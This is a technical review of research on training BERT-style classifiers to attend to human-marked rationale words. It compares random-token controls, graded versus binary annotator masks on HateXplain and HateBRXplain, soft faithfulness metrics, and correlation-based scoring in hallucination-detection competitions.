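SRA gave similar results whichever head in layers 6 to 11 it trained. This makes the method easy to use, but it also suggests that BERT's predictions don't depend much on where any one head attends. If so, one head could learn to favour marked words while the other 143 heads keep using whatever they used before.

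### Random tokens as a control

If a classifier improves after attention training, the human marks may not be the reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this by also training models to attend to randomly chosen tokens. For each text, they picked as many tokens as people had marked, avoiding the marked ones where possible. They used BERT and DeBERTa, a later transformer, with five attention losses and several training set sizes.

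The table shows BERT's F1 for classifying film reviews, averaged over the five losses. Each of the averaged results is a mean of three training runs.

| Dataset and training examples | Labels only | Random tokens | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews, 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Full reviews, 200 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Full reviews, 500 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Full reviews, 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
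| Excerpts (SST), 100 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Excerpts (SST), 200 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Excerpts (SST), 500 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Excerpts (SST), 6,541 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Training attention to match human marks usually worked slightly better than training it to match random tokens, but random tokens gave most of the improvement when there were 200 or 500 training examples. With the full training sets, neither made much difference. The small gaps between human marks and random tokens are uncertain because results for the same method often varied by several points between runs. Attention training also improved performance on texts from other sources, such as restaurant reviews, and random tokens often helped as much as human marks.

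Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the attention loss adds noise to training, which stops a model from memorising its examples. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that the model could learn them only by memorising. BERT began to memorise after about 100 training steps without an attention loss, but not with one, and the results looked very similar whether the loss targeted tokens marked by people or tokens chosen at random. Training the model to spread its attention evenly over all tokens had little effect on classification. This fits the noise explanation, because an even target doesn't favour arbitrary words.

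For full reviews, the human and random targets may also have been too similar for a fair comparison. Herrewijnen and colleagues applied a softmax to the 0s and 1s, which leaves much of the weight on unmarked tokens unless the temperature is low. The average review has 489 tokens, 33 of them marked. At a temperature of 1, the marked tokens would get 16% of the target weight, and the human and random targets would agree on about 90% of it. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because two of the five losses use the marks without a softmax. Random tokens also did almost as well as human marks on the SST excerpts, where the targets differ much more.

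### Do trained models rely more on marked words?

To test whether attention training changed which words the models used, Herrewijnen and colleagues applied SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution by averaging the effect of including it alongside different combinations of the other words. For BERT trained on all the SST excerpts, training attention on human marks raised its AUROC from 0.49 to between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on the loss. The AUROC of the SHAP scores was 0.64 without attention training and between 0.60 and 0.62 with it, so they provide no evidence that the model relied more on marked words.

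Ferreira and colleagues made a more thorough comparison, which included five methods besides last-layer attention. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa on SST and averaged the results of 15 runs. In the usual form of attention training, which they call joint, training minimises the sum of the classification and attention losses. They also tried a constrained form, which minimises the classification loss while keeping the attention loss close to its lowest possible value.

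The table shows the AUROC of four methods against the SST marks. The last column is the average F1, in percent, on four sets of reviews from other sources. Input × gradient multiplies each word's representation by the gradient of the output.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.590 | 90.1 |
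| Last-layer attention, joint | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.506 | 0.645 | 91.0 |
| Last-layer attention, constrained | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.515 | 0.683 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, joint | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.508 | 0.602 | 90.9 |
| Rollout, constrained | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.879 | 88.1 |

Joint training on last-layer attention more than doubled that attention's AUROC against the human marks. The scores for rollout and input × gradient didn't change, and ALTI's rose only a little. When Ferreira and colleagues examined the layers separately, only the last layer's scores matched the marks better.

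They conclude that the model learned to satisfy the attention loss without changing which words it used. The loss doesn't measure how earlier layers mix information between words, so the model can put its last-layer attention on "great" and still base its answer on "drags" or "plot".

Rollout is harder to satisfy in this way because it combines attention from all layers. Joint training barely changed rollout, apparently because the model prioritized classification. Constrained training did change it, and all the other methods then matched the marks better too, which is good evidence that the model relied more on marked words. But the model classified reviews less accurately, both from other sources and from SST, where F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1.

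The models that relied more on marked words did worse on new kinds of reviews, while joint training on last-layer attention improved F1 by about one point with little sign that models relied on those words more. These results contradict a common explanation of why attention training helps, which is that it makes a model use better evidence. Much of the F1 gain came from fewer poor runs, as we would also expect if the attention loss mainly prevents overfitting. However, the marks in these experiments came from the rule for SST, and annotators' highlights might be better evidence.

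### Misleading cues

Human marks have a clearer advantage when the training data contain a misleading shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues created one by changing the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of a sample of 500 full film reviews. They ended sentences with exclamation marks in the altered positive reviews and question marks in the altered negative ones, so a model could learn to classify these reviews from the punctuation alone.

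They tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the cue reversed, so that positive reviews had question marks. The table gives F1 for BERT with squared error as the attention loss.

| Training | Unmodified, 25% cues | 50% | 75% | Reversed, 25% cues | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random tokens | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
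| Human marks | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

When 75% of the training reviews contained cues (exclamation marks or question marks), training BERT's attention to match human marks raised F1 on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while training it to match random tokens barely helped. The random tokens never included the cues, so both methods drew attention away from them. The difference must come from the words people had marked, which indicate the reviewer's opinion and gave BERT something else to learn from.

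But BERT still followed the cue when it was present, and got nearly all reversed reviews wrong (F1 of 0.01). A larger λ improved performance on reversed reviews with human marks, so a stronger attention loss can further reduce dependence on the cue.

The advantage of human marks also varied with the loss and the model. With a loss that only requires marked tokens to rank above unmarked ones, human and random tokens gave BERT almost the same F1 on unmodified reviews at 75% (0.76 and 0.77). DeBERTa relied less on the cue to begin with. With absolute error as the loss, its F1 on reversed reviews at 75% rose from 0.05 to 0.37 with human marks and to 0.20 with random tokens, though the results with human marks varied widely over the three runs.

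At 75% cues, BERT became much better at classifying unmodified reviews with human marks, but the AUROC of its SHAP scores rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. SHAP may therefore miss real changes in what a model uses, which weakens the earlier evidence that attention training leaves the model's reasons unchanged. This objection applies less to Ferreira and colleagues' results, because their methods did detect a change when they constrained rollout.

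After researchers train attention to match human marks, a close match is evidence that the training worked. The highlights may well be more convincing to readers, too. To learn whether the model uses the marked words, researchers need a test that the attention training did not optimize for, such as reversing a cue and checking whether the model's answer changes.

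## Should the grades be kept or cut to a binary mask?

Dataset publishers have good reason to release the individual marks, because researchers can turn agreement shares into a mask but can't recover the shares from it. Choosing between grades and a mask is harder when researchers train a model on those marks or score a model against them.

### What a threshold discards

A threshold of 0.5 reduces the example sentence to {acting, great}. This drops the marks on "but" and "is", and hides that every annotator chose "great" but only three chose "acting". One annotator can also change the result. If one of those three had left out "acting", its share would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, but its value in the mask would have gone from 1 to 0. If 60% of all readers would mark the word, two panels of five would disagree 43% of the time about whether to keep it.

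A threshold can also remove a word that a minority's reading depends on. If only two of five annotators mark "women" in "women are terrible drivers", a majority threshold drops the word, and the mask no longer shows that the generalisation is about women.

The case for a mask is strongest in long texts. Suppose a review has 10 relevant words, which each annotator marks 80% of the time, and 190 irrelevant ones, which each annotator marks by accident 5% of the time. If each word is weighted by the share of annotators who marked it, the irrelevant words hold on average 54% of the total weight because there are so many of them. A majority mask from five annotators would keep about nine of the relevant words and, on average, 0.2 of the irrelevant ones. But it would also remove a word that only a careful minority noticed, since its share can be as low as that of a word marked by accident.

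Masks also suit the standard measures, most of which need yes-or-no marks, but those measures can miss large differences between models. The table shows two made-up models.

| Token | Agreement share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| acting | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| but | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| drags | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| plot | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
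| The, the (each) | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Model A's weights are exactly proportional to the shares. Model B puts 46% of its weight on words that nobody marked, and "drags" gets almost as much weight as "great". Yet the top two words are "acting" and "great" in both models, so both have a token F1 and an AUPRC of 1 against the mask.

### Training BERT on five kinds of target

Tsukamoto and Li compared rationale targets for training on *HateXplain*. They trained BERT to predict each post's label and, as a second task, its rationale. Both tasks used cross-entropy loss, with a λ of 100 on the rationale loss. The labels always came from a majority vote, so only the rationale targets differed. They used 15,383 posts for training and 1,924 for testing.

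For one of the five targets, they chose at random among the "and", "or" and majority masks. They adapted this method from machine translation, where a sentence can have several correct translations and a program can train on a different one each time.

| Target | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.697 | 0.132 | 0.448 | 0.664 | 0.494 | 0.096 |
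| "And" | 0.685 | 0.139 | 0.531 | 0.820 | 0.554 | 0.051 |
| "Or" | 0.676 | 0.141 | 0.579 | 0.873 | 0.573 | 0.054 |
| Majority | 0.684 | 0.141 | 0.562 | 0.859 | 0.558 | 0.072 |
| Random choice of mask | 0.690 | 0.144 | 0.569 | 0.872 | 0.526 | 0.040 |

The mean gave the best accuracy but the worst score on every measure of the rationale. Tsukamoto and Li suggest that averaged marks may help classification but give a less clear signal about which words people would choose. They recommend choosing a mask at random as a compromise, since this came second on accuracy and nearly matched "or" on AUPRC.

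The accuracy gaps are small. The mean classified about 13 more test posts correctly than the random method, and about 40 more than "or". Tsukamoto and Li trained each model only once, and they warn that the random method in particular could give different results with another seed. The 0.21 gap in AUPRC between the mean and "or" is much harder to attribute to chance, especially because the original *HateXplain* model, also trained on averaged marks, had a similarly low AUPRC of 0.626.

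It is less clear that the grades caused the low score. BERT trained on labels alone reached 0.778 in the *HateXplain* experiments, and training on noisy or blurred targets would not obviously make the match worse than training without any marks.

The random method makes the result stranger still, because its masks average out to the annotators' shares. For a word with a share of 2/3, the average loss is 2/3 of the loss for a target of 1 plus 1/3 of the loss for a target of 0, which equals the cross-entropy for a target of 2/3. So if the masks enter the loss as plain 0s and 1s, the random method and the mean train the model towards the same goal. Five passes give only a rough average, but that hardly explains an AUPRC of 0.872 for one and 0.664 for the other. The gap might come from a difference in how the program rescaled the two kinds of target, a step Tsukamoto and Li do not describe.

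### Hard and soft targets in two languages

Muscato and colleagues judged grades more favourably. They tested three groups of targets. "Hard" targets are majority masks. "Soft" targets combine graded rationales with graded labels (the annotators' vote shares). "Intermediate" targets pair a single label with either the words that any annotator marked, randomly sampled words, or every word in the text.

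They applied these to two existing training methods, SRA and masked rationale prediction (MRP). SRA trains a single attention head to match human marks. MRP first trains BERT to predict hidden rationale marks and then to classify. They used *HateXplain* and the Portuguese dataset HateBRXplain, and tried several losses with the soft targets. The table gives their main results, with the "or" rule labelled "any annotator".

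| Dataset and method | Target | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, SRA | Majority | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| | Any annotator | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| | Graded, soft cross-entropy | 0.687 | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 |
| | Graded, KL divergence | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| HateXplain, MRP | Majority | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
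| | Any annotator | 0.703 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| | Graded, KL divergence | 0.704 | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| HateBRXplain, SRA | Majority | 0.904 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| | Any annotator | 0.897 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| | Graded, soft cross-entropy | 0.896 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
| | Graded, KL divergence | 0.909 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| HateBRXplain, MRP | Majority | 0.902 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
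| | Any annotator | 0.899 | 0.356 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
| | Graded, squared error | 0.918 | 0.347 | 0.466 | 0.526 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally do better. The SRA results on *HateXplain* support this, with an AUPRC of 0.798 for graded targets and 0.753 for the majority mask. But the majority mask had the higher AUPRC in the other three comparisons, and the gap was much larger with MRP on *HateXplain* (0.745 against 0.435). The majority mask also had the best token F1 on HateBRXplain with both methods.

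In their conclusion, they also count intermediate targets as "softer", although the words that any annotator marked form a binary mask. When that mask performs best, the result supports a lower agreement threshold rather than graded weights.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of graded rationales, because the soft models had graded labels too, and usually a different loss. The graded labels have a clearer benefit. Muscato and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the labels the annotators had chosen, in proportion to their votes. For SRA on *HateXplain*, this score rose from 0.644 with hard targets to 0.694 with graded ones and KL divergence. We would expect this increase when a model trains on vote shares and is then scored against them.

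Comparing soft cross-entropy with KL divergence gives a rough idea of how much scores vary for incidental reasons. Both losses push attention towards the same weights, yet AUPRC on *HateXplain* was 0.725 with one and 0.798 with the other, a wider gap than between hard and soft targets. Muscato and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so their results don't show how much the scores would change with another seed. They also report only the best-performing configurations, and soft targets had more chances of a lucky result because they were tried with more losses.

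Their significance tests don't show which target trains a better model either, because they only compare binary measures with their graded counterparts, such as ordinary accuracy with the version based on vote shares. Across about ten configurations, there were no significant differences on HateXplain and several on HateBRXplain.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies trained BERT on majority masks from *HateXplain*, so their results can be compared directly. Tsukamoto and Li's model was better at ranking words, with an AUPRC of 0.859 against 0.753 for the SRA model, but the SRA model was far better at matching spans, with an IOU F1 of 0.539 against 0.141. The training method evidently matters at least as much as whether the target is graded.

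SRA trains one attention head in layer 8, while Tsukamoto and Li added rationale prediction as a separate task. How researchers read out the weights also matters, and the best choice varied by dataset. Muscato and colleagues found that averaging attention over all rows worked best on HateXplain, while using the classification token's row worked best on HateBRXplain.

The scoring also tends to favour masks. A model that reproduced the agreement shares exactly would get an AUPRC of 1 against the "and", majority or "or" mask, since each mask consists of the words with the highest shares. But real models make errors, and with graded targets a smaller error can put an unmarked word above a marked one. With the shares divided by their total, "is" has a target of 0.10 and "drags" has 0. An error of 0.06 in the wrong direction on each would put "drags" (0.06) above "is" (0.04). With the "or" mask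 divided equally among its four words, "is" has a target of 0.25, and the same errors would leave it at 0.19, still above "drags" at 0.06. Training on the mask therefore makes it easier to separate marked words from unmarked ones, which is all that AUPRC measures. Putting "great" above "acting" does not raise the score when both are in the mask.

Muscato and colleagues classify AUPRC as a soft measure and describe computing it with graded human rationales. The usual calculation allows grades only in the model's scores, and they don't explain how they adapted it.

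Measures that compare a model with human marks can disagree. Across Muscato and colleagues' configurations, the correlation between IOU F1 and AUPRC was 0.01 on HateXplain and 0.35 on HateBRXplain. For SRA on HateXplain, training on randomly sampled words gave the highest IOU F1 (0.557), so a researcher using only that measure would have recommended it, but it gave a lower AUPRC than the majority mask (0.681 against 0.753).

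### Removing words by degrees

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency normally remove or keep whole words, so they would treat models A and B alike if the rationale were the top two words. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft versions that use all the weights. They represent each token as a vector and randomly set some of its entries to zero:

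- For soft comprehensiveness, a token with weight a loses each entry with probability a. If "acting" has a weight of 0.6 and its vector has 100 entries, about 40 survive.
- For soft sufficiency, the token keeps each entry with probability a, so about 60 survive.

They then compare the model's confidence before and after. If p is the probability of the predicted class for the full text, p(removed) and p(kept) are the probabilities after each kind of masking, and p(blank) is the probability when every entry is zero, their formulas amount to the following, provided that p is greater than p(blank):

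soft comprehensiveness = max(0, p − p(removed)) / (p − p(blank))

soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p − p(kept)) / (p − p(blank))

Suppose p is 0.80, p(blank) is 0.50, p(removed) is 0.62 and p(kept) is 0.74. Soft comprehensiveness is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6, and soft sufficiency is 1 − 0.06/0.30 = 0.8. Higher values are better for both, whereas lower values are better for the ERASER version of sufficiency.

Zhao and Aletras tested the measures by checking how often each scored a real explanation above random weights. They used five explanation methods, including attention, on four datasets.

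| Measure | Whole words | By degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better on average, though soft comprehensiveness did worse than ordinary comprehensiveness on reading comprehension, and soft sufficiency did worse than ordinary sufficiency on news. Only soft comprehensiveness beat the 50% expected from picking the real explanation at random, and by a small margin. Ties may explain some of the low figures, because a tie counts as a failure and the formulas give the same score to any two explanations whose masking leaves the model at least as confident as before. Some of the explanations may also have been no more faithful than random weights.

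Soft measures also avoid having to choose a rationale length. Zhao and Aletras argue that researchers should judge the full set of weights and treat any cut-off as a matter of presentation. But without a fixed length, the scale of the weights affects the score. A weight of 1 on every token would get perfect scores on both soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, because the first would remove the whole text and the second would keep it all. Attention weights average only 0.005 in a 200-token review, so soft comprehensiveness hardly changes the text and soft sufficiency erases almost all of it, which lowers both scores.

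*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the score for a random baseline, so values above 1 are better than random. This makes the results easier to compare, but it corrects for scale only if the random weights have the same total as the real ones.

Muscato and colleagues used a version without randomness, which multiplies the whole vector by the weight or by 1 minus the weight. Across their configurations on HateXplain, soft and ordinary comprehensiveness correlated at 0.41, while soft and ordinary sufficiency correlated at −0.46. On HateBRXplain, the figures were 0.01 and −0.21. These are rough estimates because there were so few configurations, but they give no reason to treat the soft measures as more precise versions of the ordinary ones.

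### Correlation with annotators' shares

No mask is needed if a model's weights are compared directly with the share of annotators who marked each part of the text. Competitions to detect hallucinations, passages that a language model generates without support, have made this a standard way to score graded marks. One of them, SemEval-2025 Task 3, covered 14 languages and attracted 43 teams. Several people mark each text, and each character gets the share who marked it. These marks identify errors rather than reasons for a label, but they have the same form as a rationale.

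*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on answers and captions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian, which followed the scoring of an earlier competition. Programs had to estimate the probability that each character was part of a hallucination. For each text, the organisers calculated Spearman's rank correlation between these probabilities and the share of annotators who had marked each character as hallucinated. They then averaged the correlations.

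Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank, giving tied values their average rank. The table shows the calculation for model B, using words for brevity. The mean rank of the eight words is 4.5, and each product is the difference between one rank and 4.5 times the difference between the other rank and 4.5. For "great", that is 3.5 × 2.5 = 8.75.

| Token | Share | Rank | Model B | Rank | Product |
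|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 8 | 0.15 | 7 | 8.75 |
| acting | 0.6 | 7 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.75 |
| but | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.05 | 2 | −2.5 |
| is | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.04 | 1 | −3.5 |
| drags | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.14 | 5.5 | −2 |
| plot | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.14 | 5.5 | −2 |
| The | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.09 | 3.5 | 2 |
| the | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.09 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Total | | | | | 11.5 |

The squared distances from the mean rank add up to 36.5 for the shares and 41 for the model, so:

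ρ = 11.5 / √(36.5 × 41) = 0.30

Model A has the same ranks as the shares, so its correlation is 1. The correlation therefore separates two models with equal token F1 and AUPRC. If we replace the shares with the majority mask, most of the difference disappears, with A at 0.81 and B at 0.77.

Scoring characters instead of words changes the result, because long words count for more. Model B's correlation rises to 0.55 when each letter is counted and spaces are ignored, since the two words it ranks much too low, "but" and "is", have only five letters in total.

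A rank correlation depends only on order, so the measure does not reward well-calibrated confidence as Vázquez and colleagues say it does. Halving every probability would make a model less well calibrated without changing its score. Mean absolute error would reflect the change, provided the model's weights are on the same scale as the shares.

The competition also used a binary measure, the intersection over union of the characters that any annotator marked and those the program gave a probability above zero. Model B gives every word some weight, so its predicted span is the whole sentence and it scores 16/31, or 0.52. Any model that uses raw attention weights would have this problem, since a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

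The leading programs had similar results in each language.

| Language | Leading team | Correlation | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | TÜRKSAT | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| French | vroom-vroom | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Italian | vroom-vroom | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Chinese | vroom-vroom | 0.61 | 0.53 |

TÜRKSAT combined the judgments of several language models into graded marks in its early systems, and trained smaller models on the results in its later ones. Vroom-vroom trained models to insert marks into the text, each with a confidence level.

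Programs that did well on one measure generally did well on the other, which was not the case for IOU F1 and AUPRC in Muscato and colleagues' experiments. The competition's 27 teams ranged from weak to strong, so the two measures were more likely to agree than they would be when comparing variants of two methods. A binary mask may therefore be good enough for finding the best of many programs.

Neither measure reliably separates close competitors. Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test data and re-ranked the programs, using a stricter correlation that also required the right category of error. The top English program's rank had a 95% interval from 1 to 10.

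Graded scoring still needs a yes-or-no rule for texts in which nobody marked anything. Every character in such a text has the same share, so the correlation is undefined. The organisers gave a program full credit if it also marked nothing and no credit if it marked something. Between 15.5% and 25.5% of the test texts in each language had no marks, so a program that never marked anything would have averaged between 0.155 and 0.255 on correlation. Vázquez and colleagues suggest a separate measure of whether a program is right to leave a text unmarked.
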